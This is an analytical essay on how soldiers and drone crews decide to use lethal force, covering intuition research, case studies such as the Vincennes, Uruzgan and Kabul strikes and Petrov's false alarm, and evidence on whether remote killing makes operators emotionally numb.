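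System 2 can also check the impressions that System 1 produces, but it often doesn't. In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked for the price of the ball, most people immediately think of ten cents. The correct answer is five cents, which a few seconds of arithmetic would show, but about half of the students at top American universities get it wrong, as do up to 90% at less selective ones. Kahneman and Klein note in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that monitoring one's own thinking takes effort, so people do it worse while they are busy with another demanding task. An officer following three radio channels has less attention left to question her first impression.

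### Deciding without comparing options

In the mid-1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders about how they made decisions at fires. Klein reports in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* that in over 80% of the decisions, the commanders recognised the situation as a typical one and knew from experience what to do. There was any sign of comparing options side by side in fewer than 12%. The researchers had expected the commanders to compare just two options, rather than the full list a careful decision-maker is supposed to consider.

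Klein's recognition-primed decision model describes the process in steps:

1. The commander recognises a familiar pattern, which brings a plausible action to mind.
2. She imagines carrying out that action and pictures what would happen.
3. If it seems to work, she acts.
4. If she foresees a problem, she changes the plan or looks again at what kind of situation she is in. If she can't fix the plan, she imagines the next most plausible action.

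Commanders use System 1, which is fast and intuitive, to recognise a situation, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate, to imagine how a response would unfold. Suppose an experienced officer sees two men loading a pickup truck and recognises a rocket team about to move. She thinks of a strike on the open road. When she pictures it, she realises that the truck will be passing a market as the missile lands, so she decides to wait until the truck has crossed the bridge. She does not compare the strike with sending a patrol or leaving the truck alone.

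This is fast, and the strike, as imagined, protects the people in the market. But imagining it tests whether the strike would work much more than whether the belief behind it is true. The strike on the far side of the bridge would hit the men just as well if they were farmers.

Klein's evidence is also limited because it came from people's memories of their own thinking, and Kahneman and Klein accept that people cannot reliably explain why they decided something. Researchers have since found the pattern Klein described in other fields, including military command. They have shown how experienced people decide, but not how often they are right.

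### When to trust a hunch

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started with opposing views of expert intuition. Klein had spent years admiring fire commanders. Kahneman, as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, had interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

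The two men agreed that a hunch deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nursing in newborn intensive care meets both conditions. Some nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Babies with infections soon become visibly ill, so nurses find out whether they were right. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus among researchers that expertise develops only under conditions that can be specified.

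War may be regular enough for people to develop reliable intuitions about it. Kahneman and Klein group it with poker as an uncertain activity in which better moves still improve the odds. But skill in one part of a job does not carry over to the rest. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that found expertise among people who interpret photographs and poor performance among intelligence analysts. An operator watching a drone feed does both jobs, so she may be excellent at telling a pickup from a minibus but no better than a novice at judging what the passengers intend.

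Poor feedback is a bigger problem. A fire commander who judges that a floor will hold soon learns whether it did. An operator may finish her shift before anyone has counted the dead, and if her unit records every dead man as a fighter, the records will make her hunches look right even when they were wrong. Kahneman and Klein mention a doctor in the early twentieth century who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by examining their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he was infecting them.

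An operator also cannot rely on how certain she feels. People tend to feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is poor, so three weak reports that all come from the same informant can be more convincing than one good report.

### Forcing the facts to fit, and failing to choose

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, notice and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks, and to discount evidence against it. An officer who expects enemy fighters on the ground may mistake a long shadow for a rifle. In scenario fulfilment, which goes further, a person misperceives or misreports clear information so that it matches an expected story. For example, a radar operator who expects an attack might read that an aircraft is climbing and report that it is diving.

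Decision inertia is a failure to choose when every option looks bad. Alison, Power and colleagues (2015), in *Decision inertia*, studied it in a two-day simulated disaster involving 194 people from 14 agencies, including the police, fire and ambulance services and the military. Teams got stuck when a problem had no deadline, involved several agencies and lacked an agreed overall goal. They talked less to other agencies and looked for information they did not need. According to *Decision inertia in critical incidents*, people in this state go over the same options again and again, rather than avoiding the problem, because they know that delay is dangerous. They learn nothing new and continue until the chance to act has gone.

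Neil Shortland, Laurence Alison and Joseph Moran applied this research to soldiers in their book *Conflict*, which draws on interviews with veterans of Afghanistan and Iraq about "least-worst" decisions, as RealClearHistory's *Inside How Soldiers Make Decisions in Combat* (2021) describes. The book's chapter *Decisional Conflict* argues that the recognition-primed model does not explain such decisions well. A soldier may recognise exactly what is happening but find every action it suggests terrible. Shortland and his colleagues have also proposed SAFE-T, a model that follows a decision from assessing the situation to forming a plan and carrying it out, and identifies the ways people can stall. The research is still thin. May and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, despite many studies of how people make decisions, there is a gap in research on why they sometimes fail to make one.

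Joel showed inertia when he kept asking for another pass of the camera until his authorisation lapsed, and on one of his two days it did no harm. An officer who cannot decide leaves a weapon unfired if it needs approval (a human in the loop), but lets the attack go ahead if the weapon will fire unless somebody stops it (a human on the loop). Inertia is therefore more dangerous to civilians in the second case, although soldiers waiting for air support may die because of it in either.

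### USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with fighter jets. The *Vincennes*'s crew saw an unidentified aircraft approaching that did not answer their radio warnings. One operator briefly picked up a military identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and from then on most of them believed an F-14 was about to attack.

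Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American investigation. His report, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left his equipment set to the airfield while the airliner flew on. The airliner transmitted a civilian code throughout. One officer jumped up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was possibly a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

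The ship's recordings show the airliner climbing steadily until the missiles hit it. But in the last minute or so, the sailor who relayed tactical information reported that it was losing height and gaining speed, and by the end he was shouting. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the reports on without checking the screen in front of him, which would have shown the climb. Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but held back. He fired two missiles when it was about ten miles away, killing all 290 people on board.

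The flight lasted seven minutes. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He spent most of that time watching the gunboats while his ship heeled over in a high-speed turn with one gun out of action. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

The recordings differed so much from the crew's testimony that Fogarty sent for a psychiatrist and a physiologist. Based on their advice, he wrote that stress, fixation on a task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. The sailor was convinced that he was tracking an F-14 and appeared to have unknowingly made the evidence fit that belief, a process the specialists called "scenario fulfillment".

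The explanation is plausible, but nobody proved it. The two specialists arrived after the formal hearings had closed. Fogarty also offered a simpler possibility: the sailor mixed up range and altitude, or he read out the falling range and his listeners took it for altitude. The crew's memories were unreliable too. One supervisor recalled the aircraft at 7,800 feet before the missiles struck, but it was at that height 33 seconds afterwards, as it fell into the sea.

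Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought the last one may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the warnings had gone unanswered and time was short. Crowe had earlier told the public that the airliner was diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that all of this was wrong. Fogarty found no negligence by anyone in the US Navy, and held that Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly towards a battle.

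The best evidence that another judgement was possible comes from the American frigate *Sides*, which was about 18 miles away and tracked the same aircraft. Her captain decided that it was no threat, partly because F-14s had little ability to attack ships and partly because it was giving off no radar signals. Two of his crew had identified it as a flight of Muslim pilgrims. But the *Sides* was not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was not flying straight at her. The comparison suggests that Rogers's situation shaped what his crew saw, but it doesn't show whether stress, expectation or the danger itself had the most influence.

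Rogers had also helped to create that situation. The *Vincennes* was chasing gunboats inside Iranian waters at the time, according to ADST, an American archive of diplomatic history. Some of his responsibility may come from an earlier choice, made when he had more time to think, as with the drunk driver.

### The convoy in Uruzgan

A lack of time cannot explain what happened in the Afghan province of Uruzgan on 21 February 2010. American special forces and Afghan troops had landed before dawn near the village of Khod, where they expected to find a Taliban explosives factory. They intercepted radio messages telling fighters to prepare an attack. A few miles away, an aircraft crew spotted three vehicles driving towards the village, and a Predator drone crew in Nevada then followed them for nearly four hours.

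*The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021), a report for Article 36, reconstructs those hours from transcripts in the military's file. The crew believed they were watching Taliban fighters on their way to outflank the troops. They reported three rifles, but nobody found a weapon afterwards. When they saw a scuffle beside one vehicle, they passed on a "potential use of human shields". When the passengers got out to pray, the pilot took it as proof: "Praying? I mean seriously, that's what they do."

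Image analysts in Florida, watching the same video, reported children more than once. The drone crew disputed this, and after some negotiation the description was changed to "adolescents". The controller who coordinated aircraft from the ground said that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon is just as dangerous. By then the vehicles had turned away from the village. They had been driving west for almost three hours and were 21 kilometres from Khod when two helicopters destroyed them.

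The passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted, and were travelling together in the dark for safety. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured. Village elders named 23 dead, while the military's first inquiries identified 15 or 16.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, blamed the drone crew for inaccurate reports and for ignoring or playing down signs that the vehicles held civilians. He also blamed poorly run command posts, which failed to give the ground commander the analysis he needed. Four officers received reprimands and two received milder admonishments. A letter of reprimand usually ends an officer's career, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). But McHale found no breach of humanitarian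 law or of the rules of engagement, the military's orders on when its forces may shoot.

This looks like a clear case of confirmation bias. The crew counted driving towards the troops as a threat and driving away from them as "flanking", so nothing the vehicles did could have cleared the people inside. Holder offers an explanation that has less to do with perception. The rules of engagement required the crew to identify weapons, men of fighting age and hostile intent. The crew wanted a strike and treated these requirements as a list to complete. They asked whether each thing they saw would help to justify the attack, and never seriously asked whether the passengers might be ordinary travellers.

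Holder writes for a group that campaigns for tighter rules on weapons, and he accepts that one operation cannot show whether other crews work this way. The transcripts still support his explanation, which is compatible with confirmation bias, since a person who expects fighters will also find it easier to judge that the procedure's criteria are met. The difference matters for improving such decisions, because rest might help a crew who misread a shadow when tired but would do less for one whose procedure never required them to look for evidence of innocence.

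### The white Corolla in Kabul

In late August 2021, American forces were evacuating people from Kabul airport, where a suicide bomber had just killed many people. They had intelligence that the next attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. On 29 August they picked one out and watched its driver from the air for eight hours (The Intercept, 2021). The driver, Zemerai Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, but they believed he was working with the local branch of Islamic State.

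A drone crew fired a missile at the car in the courtyard of Ahmadi's home, killing him, two other men and seven children. The youngest child was two and two others were three, according to a list of names published by CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war. The Pentagon defended the strike as a success for weeks before calling it a "tragic mistake" (Michigan Public, 2021).

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the air force's inspector general, then reviewed what had gone wrong and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). He found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him describing "an aggregate process breakdown, in which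 many people are involved".

Said's team also found that a child was visible on the video, in the compound, two minutes before launch. CBS News quotes Said as saying of the strike team, "They 100% did not pick up on the child." This was a failure of moral attention in the simplest sense, but its cause is unclear. People who were numb, exhausted, or just concentrating on the car could all have missed a small figure. Said's reviewers had the advantages of already knowing that children had died and being able to replay the video. He acknowledged the second, telling reporters that he had "the luxury of time" over weeks while the strike team had hours, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*.

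Said's full report on Kabul is classified, so outsiders have only his word that confirmation bias was at work and can't see who discounted which evidence. In the Uruzgan case, they can read line by line how the crew talked themselves into a mistake.

### Petrov's false alarm

Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of human judgement succeeding. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system, when it reported a missile launched from the United States and then four more. The Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with the United States were very tense. Petrov's instructions were to report the warning to his superiors as an attack. He judged it to be a false alarm, and 23 minutes later, when nothing had landed, he knew he was right.

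Two accounts differ on what he did in between, but in both he refused to present the warning as real. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* says he decided not to report the launches to his superiors. In an Associated Press interview, published by the Los Angeles Times as *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he said he had told his commander that the system was giving false information.

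Petrov told the interviewer that he "had to decide how reliable the information sent by the computer was," although people often tell this as a story about conscience. He said he had no time to wonder whether he would be starting a world war. He doubted the warning partly because his training had led him to expect an all-out American attack, and five missiles were too few for that. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77* (2017) reports that the satellite system was fairly new and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar, which he considered more reliable, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*.

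Petrov reasoned from what he expected, much as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. The crew expected an attack, and the airliner seemed to fit. Petrov thought an American attack would be huge, so a warning of five missiles did not match his expectation. If the United States had opened a war with five missiles, that expectation would have misled him. But unlike the adviser on the *Vincennes*, who did not look at his own screen, Petrov considered that the warning itself might be wrong and looked for other evidence.

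Petrov does not meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition, because nobody has had practice at recognising real nuclear attacks. He put his own chances of being right at 50/50. His decision was sensible but owed a lot to luck, and another officer on the rota might not have made it.

### How often does human judgement succeed?

These four cases can't show how often people make wrong decisions about force, because they were chosen for study on the basis of their outcomes. Investigations begin after forces shoot down an airliner or kill a family. If a crew watches a convoy for four hours, decides it is probably a wedding party and lets it pass, there is no investigation. To calculate an error rate, researchers would need to know the total number of decisions and how many were wrong, including strikes that armies still count as successes, as the Kabul strike was for nearly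 three weeks. Three notorious errors in 33 years could fit an error rate of one in ten decisions or one in ten thousand.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge a decision. If the vehicles in Uruzgan had been full of fighters, the crew's readiness to see rifles in blurred shapes might have passed for experience. "Confirmation bias" is an easy label for anyone who turned out to be wrong. To test for it properly, researchers would have to check whether people with the same expectations also held on to them when they were right, and whether people without them read the same video differently. The Florida analysts and the captain of the *Sides* provide a little of this evidence, because they saw much the same things as the people who erred but reached different conclusions.

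Said warned reporters several times against drawing wider lessons from what he called a "very unique" strike, made in a hurry and under severe threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that his own account raises serious doubts about the methods behind the whole drone programme. Said is right that one strike cannot establish how common such errors are. But the Uruzgan strike is enough to show that hours of live video and several observers do not guarantee that people will notice children or act on what they notice.

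Holder recommends that states publish transcripts, cockpit recordings and video from ordinary operations as well as disasters. Researchers could then count refusals and near misses. When he wrote in 2021, the Uruzgan file was still the only public record of what a military drone crew said to one another during a live operation.

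## Does killing through a screen make operators numb?

The Predator crew who followed the convoy in Uruzgan sat in Nevada, in no danger, and knew the passengers only from video. Critics of armed drones have long suspected that killing through a screen makes operators emotionally numb. Operators smell nothing and hear few screams, and what they see may look like a game. Researchers know a fair amount about how crews react to a single strike, but very little about how those reactions change over years.

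### The argument that distance deadens feeling

In his book *On Killing*, the former American army officer Dave Grossman argued that people find it harder to kill the closer they are to their victim. Bomber crews in the Second World War understood that they were killing civilians, but from high above they could deny it emotionally. Drone crews are much further away, so on a simple reading of Grossman they should find killing easiest. Philip Alston, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, warned in 2010 of a "playstation mentality to killing". Christian Enemark, in *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury*, calls such claims the "video-game problem", though he doubts them.

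Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est argued in *The cubicle warrior* (2010) that the whole arrangement of people and technology conditions operators to dehumanise the enemy, which leaves them morally disengaged. They thought that someone who attacks blips on a screen may not be fully aware that the blips represent people.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, described a "moral buffer" in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006). This is a form of psychological distancing that lets people separate themselves ethically from what they do. She thought that a computer interface could create a moral buffer, and that the danger grew when people treated the interface as a legitimate authority. The buffer does not depend on physical distance, so an officer in the next street could still have one if all she sees of a family is a red diamond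 on a map.

People also tend to feel less for each victim as the number of victims rises, which the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues call "compassion fade". The decline can begin with the second victim, so that a photograph of one hungry child draws more sympathy than a photograph of two. Most of the experiments measured feelings and donations to charity, so they are only indirect evidence about killing. But they suggest that an analyst working through a list of eighty names may feel less for any of them than a crew following one man would feel for him.

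Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026), in *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, tested the effect of remoteness by asking students to kill ladybirds. The students were told they were trying out a machine that crushed insects for dye and DNA samples. Each was told to kill at least two ladybirds and could kill up to ten, but the switch only operated a noisemaker. About half the students sat two feet from the machine, and the others operated it from another room over a video link with sound. Ten students saw through the trick, which left 205.

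The remote students felt less bad about killing the ladybirds. Their negative feelings averaged 5.1 on a nine-point scale, against 5.9 for those beside the machine, a modest difference of a little under half a standard deviation. They also killed slightly more ladybirds, 5.0 beyond the required two against 4.4, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance. In an earlier experiment with the same machine, the difference was significant for killing but not for feelings. Students who felt worse killed fewer insects, which fits the idea that bad feelings hold people back. But they rated their feelings afterwards, so those who killed the most may have convinced themselves by then that they didn't mind.

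This is useful evidence because Katz and colleagues assigned people to the two rooms at random, which researchers can't do with killing in war. It supports a mild version of the distance argument, that a screen somewhat weakens the emotional response to killing. It doesn't show numbness, since even the remote students scored in the middle of the scale. The students also hadn't watched a particular ladybird for weeks before the experiment, as some drone operators watch a person before a strike.

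### Lee's distance paradox

British crews of the Reaper, a large armed drone that can circle over a place for many hours, spend weeks watching particular people. Peter Lee, of the University of Portsmouth, spent time with both of the Royal Air Force's Reaper squadrons between 2016 and 2018 and did 90 interviews with crew members, their partners and others around them. In *The Distance Paradox*, Lee argues that for most of the history of air power, airmen moved further from their victims physically and psychologically. Reaper crews are further away than ever but can see their victims clearly again.

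Lee compares Reaper crews with James McCudden, a British fighter pilot who shot down a German aircraft from about 100 yards in January 1918. Lee thinks a Reaper crew's view at full zoom is not much different from McCudden's at that range, and that they see what happens next far more clearly. McCudden wrote about wreckage and "the Hun", not about the two men he had killed. Lee thinks a Reaper crew would find it hard to keep using such language. One pilot told him about watching a man for weeks, learning when he ate and when he drove to the mosque, and seeing him play with his children. After a strike, the crew kept the aircraft overhead while others brought the body to the man's family. They saw someone fall to the ground, sobbing so hard that their whole body shook.

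Crews also described physical reactions that are hard to reconcile with the idea of a bored player at a console. Lee sat behind a sensor operator who was guiding a missile towards an Islamic State fighter on a motorbike. The man held his breath for the missile's half-minute flight, then said, "My heart's beating out of my chest!" Another crew member, who had killed from both conventional aircraft and the Reaper, was surprised that his body reacted the same way both times. Lee (2019), in *Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations*, quotes his description of a dry mouth, tension, and hair rising on the back of the neck. One person's memory is weak evidence, but it usefully compares the two kinds of killing in the same person.

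However, an operator's heart may pound for reasons other than moral concern. He may be afraid of missing, or of hitting soldiers on his own side, and he knows that senior officers are watching the live video and that his squadron may show it at the next morning's briefing. One crew member, Ross, said he was troubled when a strike did not happen, perhaps because civilians were nearby, since the tension then had no release and a dangerous man was still at large. Another, Ken, had left the Reaper force, but when he saw police helicopter footage on television, his heart still sped up and he would start planning how to attack the car. He missed the work and said he had enjoyed it.

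Most of the people Lee met were affected by the work to some degree but could bear it. At one extreme, two crew members had independently found they could no longer kill, even when the strike was lawful. One of them, Jake, had been authorised to strike either of two men but could not hit both, and he asked himself what right he had to choose which would live to have grandchildren. At the other extreme, a very experienced crew member described himself as "absolutely cold" during a strike, with his heart rate barely moving.

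Lee suspects that inborn capacity for empathy explains part of the difference, although he did not measure it. He asks whether the cold crew member had always been that way or became so through experience. Interviews late in a career cannot settle this, because nobody measured the man's reaction to his first strike.

### What 111 American crew members reported

Joseph Campo, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel who had flown F-16 fighters as well as Predators and Reapers, set out to check the claims about cubicle warriors by asking the people they described. Campo (2015), in *Distance in War*, complains that the critics had relied mainly on supposition. He interviewed 111 pilots and sensor operators from thirteen squadrons, all of whom had killed by drone. He asked whether they had trembled, sweated or felt their hearts race before a strike, whether their first strike had caused an emotional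 response, how their feelings had changed over the following weeks and months, and whether the memory still stirred them. Their answers about the first strike, from Campo's full study, were as follows:

| Reaction to the first strike | Crew members, out of 111 |
|---|---|
| Physical nerves beforehand | 108 (97%) |
| Any significant emotional response | 82 (74%) |
| Positive emotion, such as pride or excitement | 63 (57%) |
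| Negative emotion, such as sadness or anger | 36 (32%) |
| Negative emotion lasting more than 48 hours | 10 (9%) |
| Negative emotion that disrupted work or private life | 7 (6%) |

Seventeen people had both positive and negative emotions about the same strike. Typically they were glad to have helped soldiers on the ground and sorry to have taken a life.

The 29 people who reported no significant emotion matter most for the question of numbness. At least 26 of them must have had physical signs of nerves beforehand, since only three people in the whole study had none. Eleven of the 29 described an emotional response to a later strike. The other 18, about one in six of everyone in the study, described none at all. Some of them may have been numb, but others may have been calm or unwilling to discuss what they felt.

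Still, the 74% figure is weaker evidence of moral attention than it seems, because most of the emotion was positive. Crew members who felt euphoric for more than a day attributed it to the success of the mission or the threat they had removed. Even the negative emotions were not always about the dead. One sensor operator was angry for days because his first weapon had missed.

Better evidence comes from what made crews feel worse, because crews numbed by the screen would probably care less about whom they hit. Among crew members, 28% had negative emotions about their first strike, excluding first strikes of the two kinds described next. The figure was 53% for strikes made while friendly troops were in danger, and 73% for strikes that killed, or nearly killed, people the crew had not meant to hit. Campo withheld the number of such strikes for security reasons and warned that it was small,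 but the differences are large. In separate interviews with 74 Predator and Reaper crew members, those who had witnessed civilian casualties were about 1.9 times as likely as others to react negatively. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2019) also found more symptoms of PTSD among operators who had seen more strikes kill bystanders.

Every one of Campo's interviewees denied that the job was a video game, and about 85% thought the comparison was not worth discussing. But one said gathering intelligence was like a game until a strike began, when "a mental switch happens instantly". Another said the work had felt like a game at first and became real only after a deployment. Twenty-two described holding back from a strike because something seemed wrong, and all of them believed they had prevented unintended deaths. Nobody could check those beliefs, but people who treated killing as a game would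 have had little reason to hesitate.

Campo's position may have affected the answers. He was a senior officer who had commanded a Reaper training squadron, and he was not a psychologist. He promised anonymity, but a young sensor operator might still hide distress or indifference from him. He also could not interview people who had left after severe trauma, although an air force psychologist told him there were fewer than ten of them in four years. He had no comparison group of fighter pilots or infantry, so his results cannot show whether drone crews feel less than other people who kill.

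The bigger problem is that Campo asked mainly about first strikes, which can show whether people arrive numb but not whether the work numbs them. His interviewees gave only hints about this. One said the adrenaline came every time. Another was unmoved by the gore in high-definition video because pictures sent back by ground troops had already desensitised him. Lee also found that, as one would expect, the racing heart faded with experience in some crew members.

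Campo did not want commanders to eliminate bad feelings. If he had found no negative responses at all, he wrote, everyone should worry that crews had lost touch with the reality of their work. He called the rate he found only moderately comforting, because nobody knows what a healthy rate would be.

### Does watching someone for longer make killing them harder?

If Lee is right that surveillance makes targets human again, crews should react more strongly to killing people they have watched for a long time. Military psychologists have described this. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *Mental Health Implications of the Remotely Piloted Aircraft (RPA) Career Field* refers to crews forming a "remote bond" with people over days, months or years. Dave Blair, a Predator pilot, and Karen House, who counselled drone crews, call it "cognitive combat intimacy". In the definition Lee quotes, this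 attachment depends on how sharp the picture is and how long the crew watches. Blair and House also write about the harm to operators' well-being.

Several of Campo's interviewees had followed a target for a long time before killing him. All of them denied feeling any personal connection, and none recalled reacting differently to those strikes. No one reported reacting differently to killing in high definition either. The interviews with 74 crew members also found that neither familiarity with the target nor video quality was associated with a significantly higher risk of bad reactions.

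This is a problem for Lee, whose vivid accounts do not compare strikes on people the crew had watched for weeks with strikes on strangers. But Campo's questions may have missed some of the effect, because he asked about deep personal knowledge or an "intimate connection". A pilot could honestly deny having either and still be upset at the sight of the man's children. High-definition video was also only slightly clearer than the already clear video it was compared with, so the comparison did not test the difference between seeing blips and seeing faces. The main change probably comes when a crew can see that the target is a person. Watching for longer may then add little for most people but a great deal for someone like Jake.

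### Could killing from safety hurt more?

Enemark agrees with Lee that the camera can restore a target's humanity, and argues that this exposes operators to moral injury. He gives two other reasons why operators are at risk of moral injury, both based on their own safety.

One reason is that soldiers have traditionally felt entitled to kill because they were ready to be killed, and drone crews don't take that risk. Brandon Bryant, a former American sensor operator, described following five men who were carrying explosives through Afghanistan. The crew waited until the men had gone to sleep, then killed them. Bryant later called it "cowardly murder". The other reason is that crews go home after each shift to a place where killing is a crime. One of Lee's sensor operators, Simmo, spent three days canoeing and abseiling with children from his local school. Eighteen hours after he got back, he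 was at work watching a prisoner being beheaded, and could do nothing to stop it.

Enemark presents these as reasons to expect moral injury and does not claim to have measured it. He predicts that a planned killing after long observation will weigh on an operator more than a strike to protect troops under fire, which is easier to justify. Campo's figures do not clearly support this, since negative emotions were more common when friendly troops were in danger and no more common after long observation. But those emotions could include fear for the soldiers on the ground as well as guilt, so Enemark's prediction remains open until somebody asks crews about fear and guilt separately. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a medical review, cites preliminary evidence that crews who carry out strikes have more moral distress and burnout than crews who only watch, which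 suggests that carrying out the strike contributes to the harm.

He also warns that a low rate of PTSD among operators would not mean that few have moral injuries. He is right, but he ties PTSD too narrowly to fear for one's own life.

An operator with a moral injury still cares about what he has done, but if he cannot bear it, he may later go numb to almost everything. By the time a researcher meets him, he may look as if he never cared.

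### Six Ukrainian pilots

Ukraine's small-drone pilots, by contrast, work near the front, defend their own country and often chase individual soldiers with cheap aircraft. *'Never look at the face'* (Terajima, 2026), in the Kyiv Independent, reports interviews with six former pilots, some of whom saw about ten Russian soldiers die every day.

Dmytro Havinskyi, a 50-year-old father of three, flew small Mavic drones until 2023. His rule was never to look at a soldier's face before killing him, because the face might stay with him for life. He said that the next day he would remember a killing only as a frightening film, but he realised that something was "still lingering somewhere inside me". Other people's war stories could bring memories back. His rule makes sense only if seeing a face on a screen can distress an operator, so the drone alone did not give him enough distance.

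Havinskyi and a younger pilot, Serhii, both thought their work was easier on the mind than an infantryman's. Havinskyi, who had served in the infantry, compared the video to a filter, and Serhii was glad that it spared him the screams and the smell of corpses. This fits the ladybird result. Serhii believes he killed about 130 people. He sometimes thinks about the village where he was born, which has 300 or 400 inhabitants and could not replace that many in ten years. He seems to be countering compassion fade by relating a total that is hard to feel anything about to a place he knows.

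Mariia, 28, called killing Russian soldiers "a joy". She despises them for invading her country, but said she does not love watching people get torn apart. She described the excitement as a psychological defence and said that working with her crew was like playing a video game. None of Campo's interviewees accepted that comparison, but they were talking to a senior officer and knew that the public already accused them of treating killing that way. Mariia felt excitement rather than numbness. She may be right that it protects her, or she may have found that explanation later for a feeling that surprised her.

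First-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through video goggles, give the operator an even closer view of the target. Tine Molendijk, who studies moral injury in soldiers, told Radboud University that killing with these drones looks cold and distant from outside but is intimate. In a typical firefight in Afghanistan, soldiers saw flames in the mountains, not the people they were killing. A drone pilot wearing goggles can follow a man so closely that the pilot is practically standing beside him. Molendijk thinks researchers need to study how pilots experience this.

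Interviews like these can show that a reaction exists, but not how common it is. Journalists interview people who are willing to talk, so they may never hear from a pilot who is too distressed to revisit the memories or too indifferent to reply. All six pilots had also left the work, and they may differ from those who stayed. Six is also a very small sample. Even if journalists had picked six pilots at random and found two of them numb, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. Lee's 90 interviews are a larger sample but still have the other problems, and he told the Kyiv Independent that trauma can affect pilots years later, when no one is interviewing them.

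### Telling one kind of calm from another

Suppose a sensor operator guides a missile onto a man in a courtyard, reports the result in a level voice and asks for coffee. At least four different states could explain her calm:

| State | During the strike | At home | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional composure | She cares what happens but stays steady | She feels things normally and can discuss the strike | She mentions the people at risk without anyone prompting her |
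| Deliberate suppression | She feels more than she shows | The feelings may return, perhaps when something reminds her | Her heart rate or private diary contradicts her manner |
| Moral disengagement | She does not see the death as her doing, or as the death of a person like herself | She feels things normally | She blames others or uses euphemisms, and reacts differently when asked to describe the man as a person |
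| Clinical numbing | She feels little | She feels little there too | A clinician finds the same flatness towards family and pleasures, usually with other symptoms |

Remarks in Campo's interviews seem to match some of these. One crew member had come to terms with killing before his first shot, which sounds like composure. Another tried to separate the killing from the tactics, which sounds like suppression. A third said, "I am the last cog in a wheel of U.S. national policy," which is close to a textbook case of passing responsibility upwards. But a single remark is not enough to classify anybody, because someone who has come to terms with killing may have done it by deciding that the victims do not count.

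Asking operators whether they take the work seriously does not help much either. About 84% of Campo's interviewees said that they were mentally engaged in combat, and he took this as a reply to the critics. But in *Moral disengagement revisited*, a letter answering criticism from Lee, Bandura (2017) explains that people at war may be morally engaged in a mission they believe is right while being morally disengaged from the killing it requires. A pilot could therefore sincerely care about protecting soldiers and still never think of the man being targeted as somebody's father.

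Private writing can reveal emotions that people suppress. Cambridge Judge Business School's *'Cubicle' warriors* (2021) describes a study of diaries that 43 US Air Force personnel involved in drone warfare had kept without being asked to by researchers. The diaries were full of moral emotion, but military culture gave the personnel few chances to express it, so an observer in the operations room might have thought that some of them felt nothing. However, people with strong feelings may be more likely to keep a diary, so this evidence could leave out people who were numb.

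Physical measurements would help only partly. A calm face with a racing heart suggests that an operator is suppressing emotion, though excitement could also explain it. A slow heart rate does not prove numbness, since Lee's "absolutely cold" crew member may only be desensitised to strikes. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to learn how he reacts to other things.

Families can see some of this. Lee interviewed Ken's wife, who agreed that he seemed relatively unaffected and had enjoyed the job. Campo asked crew members whether their relatives had noticed a change, but did not ask the relatives themselves. Sixteen of the 111 crew members reported a negative change in their social lives after their first strike, such as withdrawing from family and friends. This could be a sign of numbing, but it could also come from exhaustion or from having a secret job that nobody at home would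 understand.

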